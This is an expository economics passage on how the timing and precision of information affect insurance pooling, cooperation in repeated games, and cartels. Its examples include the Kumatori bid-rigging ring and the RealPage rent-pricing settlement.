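Long-term contracts offer some protection without compulsion. Critical illness policies commonly guarantee renewal at a premium fixed in advance, so someone who buys before taking a test can keep their cover at the agreed premium whatever the result. This works only for people who can afford cover early and whose family history hasn't already revealed their risk.

### Insurers who know more than their customers

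With enough data, an insurer may estimate a customer's risk better than she can. *Pretending Ignorance Is Bliss* (Abrardi, Colombo and Tedeschi, 2025) shows that pooling can survive this, even though each insurer could use its estimates to lure away low-risk customers. In the paper's model, two insurers each receive a private, imperfect estimate of a customer's risk, and the customer has no private information.

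In one kind of equilibrium, both insurers ignore their estimates and offer the same contract, so risks stay pooled. If one undercuts the other, the customer may infer from the low price that the insurer thinks she is low-risk. In the three-regime example, a customer who believes her risk is 40 percent will pay up to 60.2 for cover. If an unexpectedly cheap offer persuades her that her risk is only 10 percent, she will pay no more than 20.6, and she may turn down even the cheap offer. Undercutting is therefore unprofitable, and both insurers keep making a profit. In another kind of equilibrium, their offers reveal what they know, and customers get too little cover.

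Pooling of this kind protects customers from being sorted by risk, but the price is above cost, and in the model an insurer with a favourable estimate can earn more when estimates are more precise. The pooling also depends on what customers infer from an unexpected offer and on there being few insurers. As some sign of such pooling in practice, Abrardi and colleagues cite British annuity companies that collected customers' addresses, which help predict lifespan, but chose not to use them in setting prices.

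If only insurers can see the flood or fire risk scores of individual houses, pooled prices might survive, as they do in the model. If owners can see the scores too, an owner who learns that her house is safe has no reason to pay the same premium as the owner of a house by the river.

### What people do with the result

A test can also help people avoid the disease, as the farmer's warning let him sow a hardier crop. Suppose the high-risk buyer can use her result to get free early treatment. If insurers also see the result, both buyers would prefer the test to ignorance before learning their risk, provided treatment cuts hers from 70 percent to 61 or lower. If insurers can't see it and the low-risk buyer drops out, treatment has to cut the risk to about 54 percent.

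A co-leader of DNA Screen, a Monash University study, writes in BioNews that the study tested about 10,000 young adults for variants in ten genes. About one in 50 carried a variant that gave them a very high risk of an early-onset cancer or heart disease that doctors could prevent or treat early. Of the people surveyed who signed up but didn't finish, more than half gave insurance as a reason. This shows that fear of insurers keeps some people from taking a useful test, but we can't tell from their stated reasons how many would have taken it if insurers were banned from using the results.

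The Australian government expects its ban to lead more people to get tested, according to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee. If it does, more people will learn of diseases they can prevent, and more will buy insurance knowing test results that their insurer is not allowed to use. The law requires a review after every five years of operation, and each review must look for unintended consequences. The first is due after October 2031.

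## Delayed and less precise monitoring in repeated games

In a partnership, the hidden fact is often what the other partner did last week, which is a choice, unlike the weather or a person's genes. If monitoring is perfect, both partners want to learn this as soon as possible, but if the signals are noisy, patient partners can both be better off receiving them late.

### When partners can see exactly what happened

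Suppose two partners in a workshop each decide every week whether to work or shirk. If both work, each earns π = 1 that week. If only one shirks, the shirker gains an extra g = 0.5 at the other's expense, and if both shirk, they earn nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither cheated. The partners can agree to work until one of them shirks, and never to work together again after that.

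Let δ be the value of income next week relative to the same income today. If the partners see each other's conduct at the end of every week, a cheat earns 1.5 for one week and then nothing, and the agreement holds if δ is at least 0.33. If they find out only every four weeks, a cheat can shirk for four weeks before the other responds, and δ must be at least 0.76. The delay makes cheating more tempting and brings no benefit, because the partners never punish each other by mistake and so each earns 1 a week under either agreement.

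Laboratory behaviour fits this. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) let pairs of subjects switch freely between cooperating and defecting for 60 seconds while seeing each other's choices. The median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 percent in most versions of the game. Cooperation was less than half as high when the minute was divided into eight separate rounds, and almost absent when it was a single round.

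### The cost of mistaken punishment

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) studies partners who see only a noisy public signal of one another's actions. Suppose the workshop's partners can't watch each other work but hear about customer complaints. A complaint arrives in 10 percent of weeks if both work and in 30 percent if one shirks. Both would shirk if they never responded to complaints, so they agree to draw lots after each one, with some chance of ending their cooperation for good.

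This punishment sometimes falls on honest partners. Let L be the average loss it causes each of them per week, which is the chance of a mistaken break-up multiplied by the value of the future income it destroys. Let ℓ be the number of times likelier punishment is after cheating than after honest work, here 3. A partner who shirks for a week raises his own expected loss from L to ℓL, so he has no reason to shirk if

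(ℓ − 1)L ≥ g.

The cheapest threat that works makes the two sides equal, so L = g/(ℓ − 1). The best average payoff from a symmetric agreement of this kind is therefore

v = π − g/(ℓ − 1).

In the workshop, v = 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75, so a quarter of the possible income is lost to punishing people who have done nothing wrong.

Greater patience doesn't reduce this loss. More patient partners can deter shirking with a smaller chance of a break-up, but they lose more from each break-up, and the two effects cancel out. If δ is 0.9, for example, they must end the partnership after 37 percent of complaints, and it lasts about 27 weeks on average even though both always work. Patience affects only whether the agreement is possible. If δ is below about 0.77, even ending the partnership after every complaint would not deter shirking.

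### Why late reports help

Now suppose a clerk collects the complaints and reports them every four weeks. The partners agree to draw lots only if there was a complaint in all four weeks. When both work, the chance of this is 1 in 10,000. If one shirks for a single week, the chance rises to 3 in 10,000, so ℓ is still 3 and the threat must still reduce honest partners' earnings by 0.25. But they now take this loss once every four weeks instead of every week. Patient partners therefore earn about 1 − 0.25/4 = 0.94.

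A threat just large enough to deter one week of shirking also deters longer spells within the block. Shirking for two weeks doubles the gain, to 1, but makes punishment nine times as likely as under honest work, which adds 8 × 0.25 = 2 to the expected loss. The gain rises in proportion to the number of weeks of shirking, while the chance of punishment triples with each week.

For reports every t periods, the payoff is

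v = π − g/(ℓ − 1) × (1 − δ)/(1 − δᵗ).

As δ approaches 1, the last fraction approaches 1/t, so the cost of mistaken punishment falls to 1/t of its former level.

The partners would lose this benefit if they saw each complaint at once, even if they agreed to act only every four weeks. Nine times out of ten, the first week would pass without a complaint. Both would then know that no punishment could follow in that block, and they would shirk for the remaining three weeks. While the clerk keeps the record hidden, each partner must consider that every other week may have brought a complaint, so that this week will decide whether punishment follows. His incentive constraint averages over all the possible records, as the umbrella seller's did without a forecast.

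The scheme requires far more patience than weekly reports do. Four complaints in a row are so rare that the threat of a break-up deters people only if they would lose a great deal by it, so in the workshop δ must be at least 0.9996. Evdokimov and Rahman (2014), in *Cooperative Institutions*, calculate that in their experiment, where a period lasted 0.15 seconds, the same rule with blocks of only 20 periods would work only if the players expected their match to last more than 1,000 years. They also describe a stricter rule, due to Rahman, that allows punishment whenever more than half of the signals in a long block are bad. In theory, this rule achieves nearly full cooperation among reasonably patient players.

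It also matters that both partners wait for the same report. In *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011) study signals that reach each player after a random delay that the other player can't see. This delay makes cooperation harder. If no signal takes more than three weeks, the players can get round the problem by rotating through four separate games, playing one each week. By the time each game resumes, everyone has seen its earlier signals. Very patient players can do as well this way as they would without the delay, but the delay gives them no advantage.

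### Reacting too often

Partners can also change how often they revise their conduct. With perfect monitoring, shortening the period between decisions has the same effect as shortening the delay in reports or making the players more patient. Pearce and colleagues find that with noisy signals, greater patience always helps cooperation, but shorter periods and faster reports always harm it when the players are already patient.

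The harm from shorter periods depends on whether the signals are bad news or good news. Suppose complaints arrive at random, once a month on average if both partners work and three times a month if one shirks. Even if the partners revise their conduct every day, a day with a complaint is still about three times as likely when one is shirking. They can therefore still use complaints to trigger punishment and earn about 0.75.

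Now suppose the only signals are letters of praise, which arrive three times a month if both partners work and once a month if one shirks. Praise suggests that both are working, so the partners must punish its absence. A month without a letter is 7.4 times as likely if somebody is shirking, and partners who revise their conduct monthly can earn 0.92. A week without a letter is only 1.6 times as likely, and partners who revise their conduct weekly can earn about 0.14. A day without a letter is 1.07 times as likely. To deter shirking when they revise their conduct daily, the partners would have to lose more from mistaken punishment than everything they could earn, so cooperation is impossible.

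Many signals, such as a market price, fluctuate continuously. In *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that two firms selling the same good cannot collude at all if noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events, the firms can change their output quickly, and the price depends only on their combined output. Under the last condition, the price doesn't show which firm produced too much.

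Over a very short period, overproduction moves the price by much less than random noise does. Firms that judge each other by each period's price start price wars by mistake so often that the losses wipe out the gains from colluding. Judging two periods together would be more accurate, but a firm that has already seen the first period's price adjusts to it. If the price was high, a price war is unlikely, so the firm produces more. If it was low, the firm would like to produce less, but it expects its rival to make part of the cut. Each firm foresees this and overproduces from the start.

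Collusion fails even in an example where anyone looking at the price could tell whether the firms were colluding. Very long periods also hurt collusion, because a firm can profit from cheating for longer before its rival responds, so the best length is in between.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz compare their result with the history of a cartel that produced lysine, an amino acid. Its members first tried and failed to maintain a target price. They then had a trade association collect each company's output figures every month, and any company that had sold more than its share had to buy from those that had sold less. The monthly figures made the information less frequent, but they also showed which company had cheated, so we can't tell from this case how much the delay alone contributed.

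### Blurred signals

Unlike a delayed report, which eventually gives the partners all the information, a blurred one permanently withholds some of it. Blurring usually has no advantage when the signal is public. *On the Value of Information Structures in Stochastic Games* (Kim and Obara, 2023) describes the main result, which Kandori proved in 1992. For players of any given patience, a public signal that is more informative in Blackwell's sense can only enlarge the set of payoffs they can reach in equilibrium. The result assumes public strategies, under which players respond only to the public signals and not to their own past actions.

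The reason is that players can blur a precise signal themselves. If the partners receive a detailed report on last week's work, they can draw lots to decide which details count and ignore the rest for ever. Unlike the weather in the park, last week's effort has no effect on what either partner can earn now, so a detail they have agreed to ignore gives neither of them a reason to cheat. They can't ignore a complaint in this way if they plan to use it at the end of the month, because until then they would learn from it whether they are still in danger of punishment. Kandori's theorem is therefore compatible with the advantage of delay.

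Under the workshop formula, the partners earn more when the signal is sharper. If shirking made a complaint six times as likely instead of three times, they would earn 0.90 instead of 0.75. The formula doesn't depend on how often the signal arrives, so very patient partners should prefer an occasional sharp signal to a frequent vague one. Kim and Obara prove a general version of this. In one of their examples, the players see a more accurate signal in only half of all periods and nothing in the others. If they are patient enough, they can do at least as well as they would with a less accurate signal every period.

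Kandori's theorem no longer applies if players also take account of their own past actions. *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited* (Kandori and Obara, 2006) shows that such private strategies sometimes make better use of the same signals. *Less is More* (Kandori and Obara, 2003) presents a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the players can approach full efficiency as the public signal becomes *less* sensitive to their actions.

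An invented example suggests how this could happen. Two night guards share an alarm that often sounds when both are asleep and only rarely when at least one is awake. A guard who is awake learns almost nothing about the other from the alarm. But a guard who occasionally sleeps on purpose can use it as a test, because an alarm on that night almost certainly means the other was asleep too. Making the alarm rarer when just one guard sleeps hides single lapses from the public record but makes this private test more accurate. Only the guard who ran the test knows that the alarm is informative, so a strategy based on public signals alone can't use the result.

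Another exception arises in *Public information in Markov games* (Kloosterman, 2015), where the players can see each other's past actions and the public signal is about the games they will play in future. If payoffs satisfy a condition on their curvature, better forecasts shrink the set of symmetric equilibrium payoffs, however patient the players are. Early news of a bad year can undermine cooperation, as early news of the tax undermined insurance, because a partner with little future business to lose has less reason to stay honest. When Kloosterman's condition fails, less informative signals can still allow higher payoffs, but only at some levels of patience. Firms whose demand changes over time face a similar difficulty, which is one reason cartel members may hide sales figures from each other.

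Information about who knows what can also do harm. *Information can wreck cooperation* (Kamada and Kominers, 2010) gives an example with private monitoring in which the set of achievable payoffs shrinks when players learn more about what kind of signals their opponents receive.

### Too little information in large groups

Partners who make their signals too imprecise cannot sustain any cooperation, and in a large group signals can be that imprecise without anyone intending it. If a thousand people contribute to a common fund and see only a noisy total, one person's failure to pay barely changes what the others see.

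Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, measure this with differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect individuals in databases. Signals are differentially private if no single player can change the probability of any signal by more than a small factor, apart from a small extra allowance. If one player's cheating can make any signal at most 10 percent more likely, ℓ in the workshop formula can't exceed 1.1. The partners would then have to lose 5 a week to mistaken punishment to protect an income of 1. Pai and colleagues prove a much more general result that also covers private signals. For players of a given patience, if the signals reveal little enough about each individual, players in every equilibrium behave almost as they would if they played the game only once.

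But larger groups may also contain more patient people or have better records. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Moral Hazard and Repeated Games with Many Agents*, let group size, patience and monitoring vary together. They assume that chance affects each person's results, and they measure the signal by its channel capacity, C, the most it can reduce uncertainty about everyone's results on average. With N people, cooperation is impossible if C is very small compared with (1 − δ)N, where 1 − δ measures impatience. A group twice as large therefore needs roughly twice as much information or half the impatience.

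They also show that a simple scheme comes close to this limit. In each period, somebody picks M people at random and publishes their results. Cooperation is possible if M is large compared with (1 − δ)N log N. For 1,000 people, that quantity is about 70 when δ is 0.99 and about 7 when δ is 0.999. These figures give only the scale of the M required, but they suggest that a patient community can leave most of its members unobserved most of the time. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) gives a more general limit on how strong incentives can be for a given level of patience, precision of monitoring and variation in payoffs.

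Random checks work because the group can punish the individual who cheated. In the workshop or a price war, punishment hurts both parties. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that such collective punishment is almost useless in large groups, because the patience it requires grows nearly exponentially with the number of members. They point to the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel of more than 7,000 producers. It monitors each member's sales, and those who break its rules can face searches, fines and eventually the loss of their farms. Sugaya and Wolitzky know of no evidence that individual producers obey because they fear a price war. Delayed reports help in the workshop by reducing the losses from collective punishment, so their benefit is mainly relevant to pairs and small groups.

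### Laboratory tests with noisy signals

Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2012), in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, tested whether an intermediate speed of reaction is best for sustaining collusion. They had 96 subjects at Tilburg University play in pairs as rival firms, each producing 3 or 4 units. Each firm's expected profit was 2 if both produced 3 units and zero if both produced 4. If only one produced 4, its expected profit was 4 and its rival's was -1. The subjects saw only a price that included random noise. Their choices stayed fixed for one, two or three periods, depending on the group, and in theory only the two-period groups could sustain collusion.

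Over the whole experiment, subjects restricted output 24.7 percent of the time when choices lasted one period, 25.4 percent when they lasted two and 20.5 percent when they lasted three. None of the differences was statistically significant. But each subject played seven matches, and the pattern changed with experience. In early matches, cooperation was highest in the one-period group, which could react every period. It then declined in the one-period and three-period groups but not in the two-period group, which had the highest rate in the last two matches. The final difference between the one-period and two-period groups was still not significant, so the results support the theory only modestly.

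Evdokimov and Rahman tested delayed reports directly, with 248 students at the University of Minnesota. Each player earned 15 points per period if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 20 and the other player nothing. A public signal went up with a probability of three quarters if both cooperated and one half otherwise. Some pairs watched the signal live, while others saw it only at the end of each block of 100 periods, which lasted 15 seconds.

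A downward signal was twice as likely after cheating, so the workshop formula gives a best payoff of 15 − 5/(2 − 1) = 10 with live signals. With delayed reports, the players could in theory have earned more than 14.5 each. In practice, delay reduced cooperation by about 10 percentage points, from a baseline of 56 percent, and average payoffs by about 1.25 points per period. A pilot study with 66 subjects and different parameters also found that delay did harm.

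The result is strong evidence that people don't discover the benefits of delay on their own, but it doesn't refute the mathematics, which shows only that a better equilibrium exists. An average match lasted 105 seconds, so a pair with delayed reports would typically have seen about seven reports, which left little time to learn a complicated rule. Much of the difference was present from the first choice, and when Evdokimov and Rahman controlled for whether the players began by cooperating, delay no longer had a significant effect. Letting players tell each other their planned strategies raised cooperation by 11 points, and with live signals the pairs who could do this earned more than the theoretical maximum for public strategies.

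People may also reduce the harm from mistaken punishment more simply, by overlooking a bad signal. Bigoni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Fudenberg and others in which chance sometimes altered the players' choices. The successful strategies didn't punish a first apparent offence and returned to cooperation after a short punishment. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) gave some subjects noisy signals whose correlation depended on the players' actions, which in theory should help them sustain cooperation. Many subjects took account of the correlation, but they cooperated no more than a control group with independent signals, because the control group was more lenient.

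## Why cartels hide bids and sales from their own members

The partners in the workshop did better when a clerk held back the complaints for four weeks. Some cartels have gone further and arranged never to learn what their own members sold or bid. This is puzzling on the usual view of collusion, which goes back to a 1964 article by the economist George Stigler. On that view, a cartel has to catch members who secretly cut their prices, so the more its members can see of one another's prices and sales, the safer it is.

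A well-known case from Denmark supports the usual view that transparency helps sellers collude. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual ready-mixed concrete producers actually charged, hoping to increase competition. Average prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) found that neither an upturn in business nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the rise, and concluded that publication had helped the producers compete less. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), who gave the example of the two sellers in the park, accept this study as support for the usual view, then ask why several other cartels worked so hard to hide information from their own members.

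### Better information for cheats

Firms in a cartel can use information about their rivals to help the cartel, by detecting cheating and setting a collusive price that suits current demand. But a firm can also use the information to choose the moment and the price at which breaking the agreement is most profitable, as the umbrella seller did with the forecast.

Suppose two firms agree that each will sell only in its home market. Customers in each market will buy 100 units a month, at a price of up to 8 in a slow month and up to 12 in a busy one. Slow and busy months are equally common and come in random order. The home firm sees its order book before it sets its price. Its goods cost 4 a unit, so it earns 400 in a slow month and 800 in a busy one, or 600 on average. The other firm could serve the same customers at a cost of 6 a unit, but the home firm would notice and start a price war that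 wiped out the intruder's future profits.

An intruder that can't see the order book can charge just under 8, which wins the customers for certain and earns about 200, or just under 12, which wins them only in a busy month and earns about 300 on average. It will stay out if it values income next month at least a third as much as the same income now. If it can see the order book, it can wait for a busy month and earn 600, so it stays out only if it values next month's income at least half as much. Past sales figures are as useful to an intruder as the order book if busy months tend to follow one another.

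Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a general version. They assume that a firm always notices when a rival enters its home market, and that it needs to know only its own costs and demand to set its price there. More information about rivals then only helps firms cheat, because it improves neither detection nor pricing. The better the information, the more patient the firms must be to earn the full profit from dividing the market. The firms can't avoid this by agreeing to ignore some of what they know, as partners who share a public signal can, because nobody can make a firm ignore what it has learned privately.

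Hiding past conduct can help even if demand never changes. In another of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, one firm is so impatient that it will charge a low price this month only if it can charge a high one next month. Its rival would invade if it knew that a high price was coming. A go-between can tell the first firm to alternate without letting the rival know whether the high months are odd or even. The rival then never thinks a high price is more than 50 percent likely, so it stays away. Their proof covers only firms that value next month's income at between 14.8 and 14.9 percent of the same income today. They say a more complicated scheme would widen the range, but the example shows only that the effect is possible.

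### The calculator and the statistics bureau

The makers of isostatic graphite, which is used to make electrodes and semiconductors, ran a European cartel in the 1990s. At their Italian meetings they passed round a calculator, and each representative secretly added his company's sales to the total. Everyone then saw the final total, so each could work out his own company's market share but not the others'.

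The copper plumbing tube cartel, which ran from 1988 to 2001, was more open at first. Producers sent their delivery figures for each country to one man, who put them in a spreadsheet. From January 1998 they reported instead to the World Bureau of Metal Statistics, which gave them back only totals, so they shared less detail as their methods became more professional. Plasterboard makers used an independent consultant in the same way.

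These cartels were plainly illegal, so they can't have hidden the figures to comply with the law. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that the graphite and copper tube cartels also protected home markets, as their theorem requires. In the copper tube trade, intruders were easy to spot until at least 1995 because each country had its own certification label. The total can still be useful because it reflects a price cut in any market, which matters if every member must help punish a cheat.

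A simpler explanation is that companies report more honestly when their rivals won't see the report. Sugaya and Wolitzky accept that this is plausible, but note that some cartels could audit their members' books and so didn't need to encourage honest reporting. Of the four cartels that relied heavily on totals, three also divided home markets, compared with 10 of the 20 others in the same survey, but the difference is not statistically significant and doesn't settle which explanation is right. The lysine cartel also protected home markets, yet it tracked each company's output.

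### A secret bid in Kumatori

Court rulings from Japan show in more detail how a cartel hid information from its members. Contractors in the town of Kumatori took turns winning public building work. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2026) uses the rulings to reconstruct how this ring handled Obara Residences, a public housing project auctioned in August 2006. The reserve price, the most the town would pay, was 657 million yen, about 17 times the average for the other jobs on which these firms bid.

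The ring had chosen Imakatsu Construction to win. After the town's briefing, an employee of the contractors' association collected the building plans from the other four bidders so that they couldn't estimate the cost. The ring usually gave losers their bids two days before an auction. This time its go-between, Mr. Nishio, waited until the day of the auction and showed each loser a slip of paper with a number above 700 million yen. He didn't tell them that Imakatsu would bid 630 million. The losers bid between 705 and 723 million.

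The gap between the two lowest bids here was 11.4 percent of the reserve price, compared with an average of less than 1 percent in the ring's other auctions. Imakatsu could have asked for 20 million more and still won, but its low bid makes sense as protection against the other four.

Let *c* be the cost of the work and *K* the future profit that a loser would forfeit if the ring collapsed. A loser who knows that the winning bid will be *b* can bid slightly less and earn almost *b* − *c*. The ring must therefore keep its bid low enough that

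*b* − *c* ≤ *K*.

Now suppose the winner draws its bid by lot and keeps it secret. A loser who bids *b* wins the job only if the winner's bid turns out to be higher, so the condition becomes

(chance that the winner bids more than *b*) × (*b* − *c*) ≤ *K*.

A ring member who cheats may not win the job but is certain to be punished, because Kumatori published every bid and the ring would see even a failed attempt.

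Kawai and colleagues built a model of such a ring, and their figures can be applied to Obara. Costs would be about 493 million yen. The most recent winner has the least to lose because it has the longest wait for another turn, and its *K* is about 83 million. The ring's best lottery has bids between about 575 and 656 million. A loser who bid 630 million would have about a 60 percent chance of making a 137 million profit. That is worth about 83 million on average, the same as its *K*, so it would gain nothing by cheating. The average bid in this lottery is about 632 million, very close to Imakatsu's bid. With an open bid, the ring could have asked for only about 545 million. Secrecy helps the ring twice, because higher bids also make future turns more valuable, which raises *K* from about 53 million to 83 million.

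The winner is also tempted to cheat, because if the lottery gives it a low bid, it can raise the bid and still win. The go-between, who knows what he told it to bid, can deter this by threatening to end the ring. Kawai and colleagues also show how three or more firms could manage without him. Two losers each give the winner a secret random number between 0 and 1. The winner adds them, drops any whole number from the sum and uses the remainder to look up its bid. After the auction, the losers reveal their numbers so everyone can check the result.

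To estimate what secrecy was worth, the researchers set costs at 75 percent of the reserve price, which is consistent with an earlier estimate of cartel profits in Japan and with the fall in Kumatori's winning bids to 76.7 percent of the reserve price after the prosecution. They fitted a curve to the sizes of past projects and assumed that nine firms took turns. They valued income a year away at 90 percent of income today, partly because the ring might break up. On these assumptions, the ring's present and future profits are worth 525 million yen with open bids and 820 million with secret ones, a gain of about 56 percent.

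That figure needs some caution because it depends heavily on what the fitted curve implies about rare, very large jobs. In the model, secrecy raises the price only of projects above 211 million yen, because on smaller ones the ring can charge the full reserve price even with open bids. The data cover 63 auctions for this group of firms, and Obara was the only one above 200 million. There is also no sign that the ring chose its bid at random. Nishio and the owner of Imakatsu settled on 630 million at a meeting the day before. A bid that rivals can't guess has the same effect on them as a random one, but taking away the rivals' plans may account for part of the effect.

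The scheme depended on the town publishing the losing bids. If the town had published only the winner's name and bid, a bidder meant to lose could have tried to undercut the winner, and nobody would have known if it failed. Kawai and colleagues prove that secret random bids would then bring the ring no extra profit. But publishing less also makes collusion harder to detect, because investigators look for patterns such as an unusually low winning bid far from all the others.

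A ring with a go-between can sometimes do better than taking turns. According to Kawai and colleagues, Ortner, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2024) studied mediated collusion in which past wins don't affect who wins next, and worked out the best such scheme for two bidders. The go-between never tells either bidder to make a bid that is sure to lose. The two bids sometimes tie and otherwise have little correlation. This works better than taking turns because no firm has to wait last in line, where the temptation to cheat is strongest. Rings may still prefer turns, since preparing a serious bid costs money and only the firm whose turn it is has to prepare one.

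### Software that hides a boom

In the home-market example, firms did better if they couldn't see how busy their rivals were. They may also do better if they can't see how high demand is across the whole market. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies rival firms that all use the same pricing software. The software observes demand, gives every firm the same information about it and recommends a price. The firms see one another's prices and can ignore the recommendation.

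Suppose two firms sell identical goods that cost nothing to make. Customers buy *s* − *p* units at price *p*, where *s* is 8, 10 or 12 with equal probability. A monopolist would charge *s*/2. Both firms value next month's income at 54.3 percent of the same income today, and any undercutting ends the collusion for good.

If the firms know demand, they can share the monopoly profit when *s* is 8 or 10. When *s* is 12, each firm could take so much business by undercutting the monopoly price of 6 that they have to lower the price to about 3 to remove the temptation. In 1986, Rotemberg and Saloner described this pattern, which economists call a price war during a boom.

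Now suppose the software reveals demand only when *s* is 8. Otherwise it tells the firms only that demand is 10 or 12 and recommends 5.5, the best price for the average of the two. A firm that undercuts expects to gain 15.1 today and lose about the same amount in future, so it follows the advice. If it knew that *s* was 12, it would cheat, because it could gain 17.9.

| | Firms know demand | Software hides high demand |
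|---|---|---|
| Price when *s* = 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Price when *s* = 10 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Price when *s* = 12 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Average profit of both firms together | 22.6 | 25.5 |
| Average benefit to customers | 20.4 | 13.1 |

The last row is consumer surplus, the difference between what customers were willing to pay and what they paid. Customers lose 7.3 so that the firms can gain 2.9. When *s* is 10, the firms charge more than a monopolist would, because the price has to be the same as in a boom.

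Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, in their basic model, the best policy for the firms is always to have the software reveal demand up to some cutoff, and above it reveal only that demand is high. Prices therefore fall with demand in a slump but stay fixed in good times. More accurate forecasts raise the firms' profits, and with demand like that in the example, they leave customers worse off. Earlier studies were more reassuring because they assumed that the software would share its full forecast and so set off price wars. If the uncertainty is about the firms' costs instead, customers can gain from better forecasts. If the firms' products differ somewhat, the best policy may reveal the highest and lowest levels of demand and hide those in between.

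### RealPage

Sugaya and Wolitzky's longest example is RealPage, a Texan company whose software recommends rents to landlords every day. The software used lease, renewal and occupancy data from competing landlords, but RealPage didn't show them the data, even when a client asked, and said this was because of the risk of an antitrust case. Sugaya and Wolitzky argue that withholding the data would also have made clients less tempted to override the recommendations, though they found no direct evidence that RealPage intended this.

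They also draw on a study by Calder-Wang and Kim (2024), which found that landlords using pricing software charged much less than others during the financial crisis and slightly more in other years. Software that gave precise bad news and vague good news would produce this pattern. But good forecasts shared in full might produce a similar one, since the crisis was a much bigger shock than an ordinary good year. The model also leaves out landlords who don't use the software, and RealPage's clients hold only about a tenth of the American apartment rental market, although their share is far higher in some districts.

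The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that landlords had unlawfully shared information and aligned their rents through its software. RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing or paying damages (Fortune, 2025). A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). North Carolina's own case continued, WSOC-TV reported.

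The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets separate rules for running RealPage's software and for training its models. When the software recommends a rent, it may not use nonpublic data from other owners' buildings, with narrow exceptions such as using data from a different metropolitan area for a building with too little history of its own. RealPage may train its models on other owners' nonpublic data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from leases still in force. The three existing models may not distinguish between areas smaller than a state, and any new models may not distinguish between areas within the country at all.

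The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that the rules keep current rents out of the training data because most American leases last 12 months and only about 7 percent last longer. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the judgment expires after seven.

The 12-month rule doesn't help landlords collude in the way delayed reports helped the partners in the workshop, because landlords get no reports on each other's conduct. The partners' reports covered their own conduct, and they used them to decide whether to punish each other. The judgment bars RealPage from showing landlords one another's nonpublic data, however old, apart from some market surveys made before October 2024. RealPage can use the old leases only to train a model on how tenants respond, such as how likely they are to renew, and a model that can't distinguish between cities in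 the same state can't reveal which landlord cut his rents.

The age of the data also makes it harder for the software to hide high demand, as it does in Sugaya and Wolitzky's model. To do this, the software must detect whether demand is high today. In that model, a less accurate forecast never raises the firms' profit and can lower it.

The judgment still lets landlords watch one another. The software may use public data, including asking rents and advertised discounts, and in the model rivals already see one another's prices. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against monopolies, called the settlement a sham because, he argued, fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. Common Dreams, which quotes him, also reports RealPage's view that the terms endorse changes the company had already made or planned. Whether rents will fall depends partly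 on how much of their alignment came from the shared data and how much from landlords following the same advice. The judgment also addresses the advice by forbidding RealPage to reward landlords for accepting its prices or to make those prices hard to reject.

### When openness suits the cartel

Cartels have most to gain from openness when cheating is hard to see. This was probably true of Danish concrete producers, since rivals would not have seen a discount agreed privately with one builder until the authority published it. If firms that divide home markets can't always tell when a rival has entered, they need some information about each other to catch intruders. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's 2018 example of this kind, collusion is easiest with a moderate amount of information. The best amount for the cartel is smaller when demand changes slowly, because an intruder can then learn more about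 today's market from old sales figures. If this month's demand doesn't help predict next month's, past figures are useless to an intruder and full openness is best.

Patient firms also benefit from openness when news from elsewhere helps them set their own prices, because they can adjust to demand without being tempted to cheat. In related work, Sugaya and Wolitzky show that a cartel does best when its members see everything if they compete in a single market where demand falls in a straight line as prices rise. This holds whether they choose how much to produce or set prices for somewhat different products. Harrington and Ortner found in 2025 that, with such demand, pricing software should also tell its clients everything if good luck for some always cancels out bad luck for others, because there can then be no general boom to hide.

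A cartel's customers normally pay for its extra profit, whichever policy produces it. In Kumatori the customers were taxpayers. In the model, the ring's gain from secrecy is money that the town would otherwise have kept, since the same firms do the same work either way. After the criminal convictions in 2008, the mayor showed little interest in recovering money from the ring's other auctions, and some residents sued to make him do so. The Osaka District Court ordered the town to pursue claims of about 375 million yen against the bidders, and a higher court upheld the order with minor changes.

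## Advice that works only if each player sees just their own part

In Kumatori, Mr. Nishio told each losing bidder what to bid but not what the winner would bid. He was acting as a mediator, a trusted person or program that gathers information and gives players advice. His secrecy cost the town's taxpayers money. Private advice can also help people who aren't cheating anyone, but it also fails if they see one another's instructions.

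### Yield or insist

Two department heads, A and B, want money from a shared fund. Each can yield or insist on a full demand. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A insists | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this game Chicken, and these payoffs come from Aumann (1987), *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. It has three ordinary equilibria. In two, one head insists and the other yields. In the third, each independently yields with probability two thirds and expects 14/3, or about 4.67. Both would get more, 6 each, if both yielded, but if that were the plan, either could get 7 by insisting.

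A mediator can get them part of the way. It draws "both yield" half the time and each of the two unequal outcomes a quarter of the time, then privately tells each head only his own part. If they obey, each expects

½ × 6 + ¼ × 7 + ¼ × 2 = 5.25.

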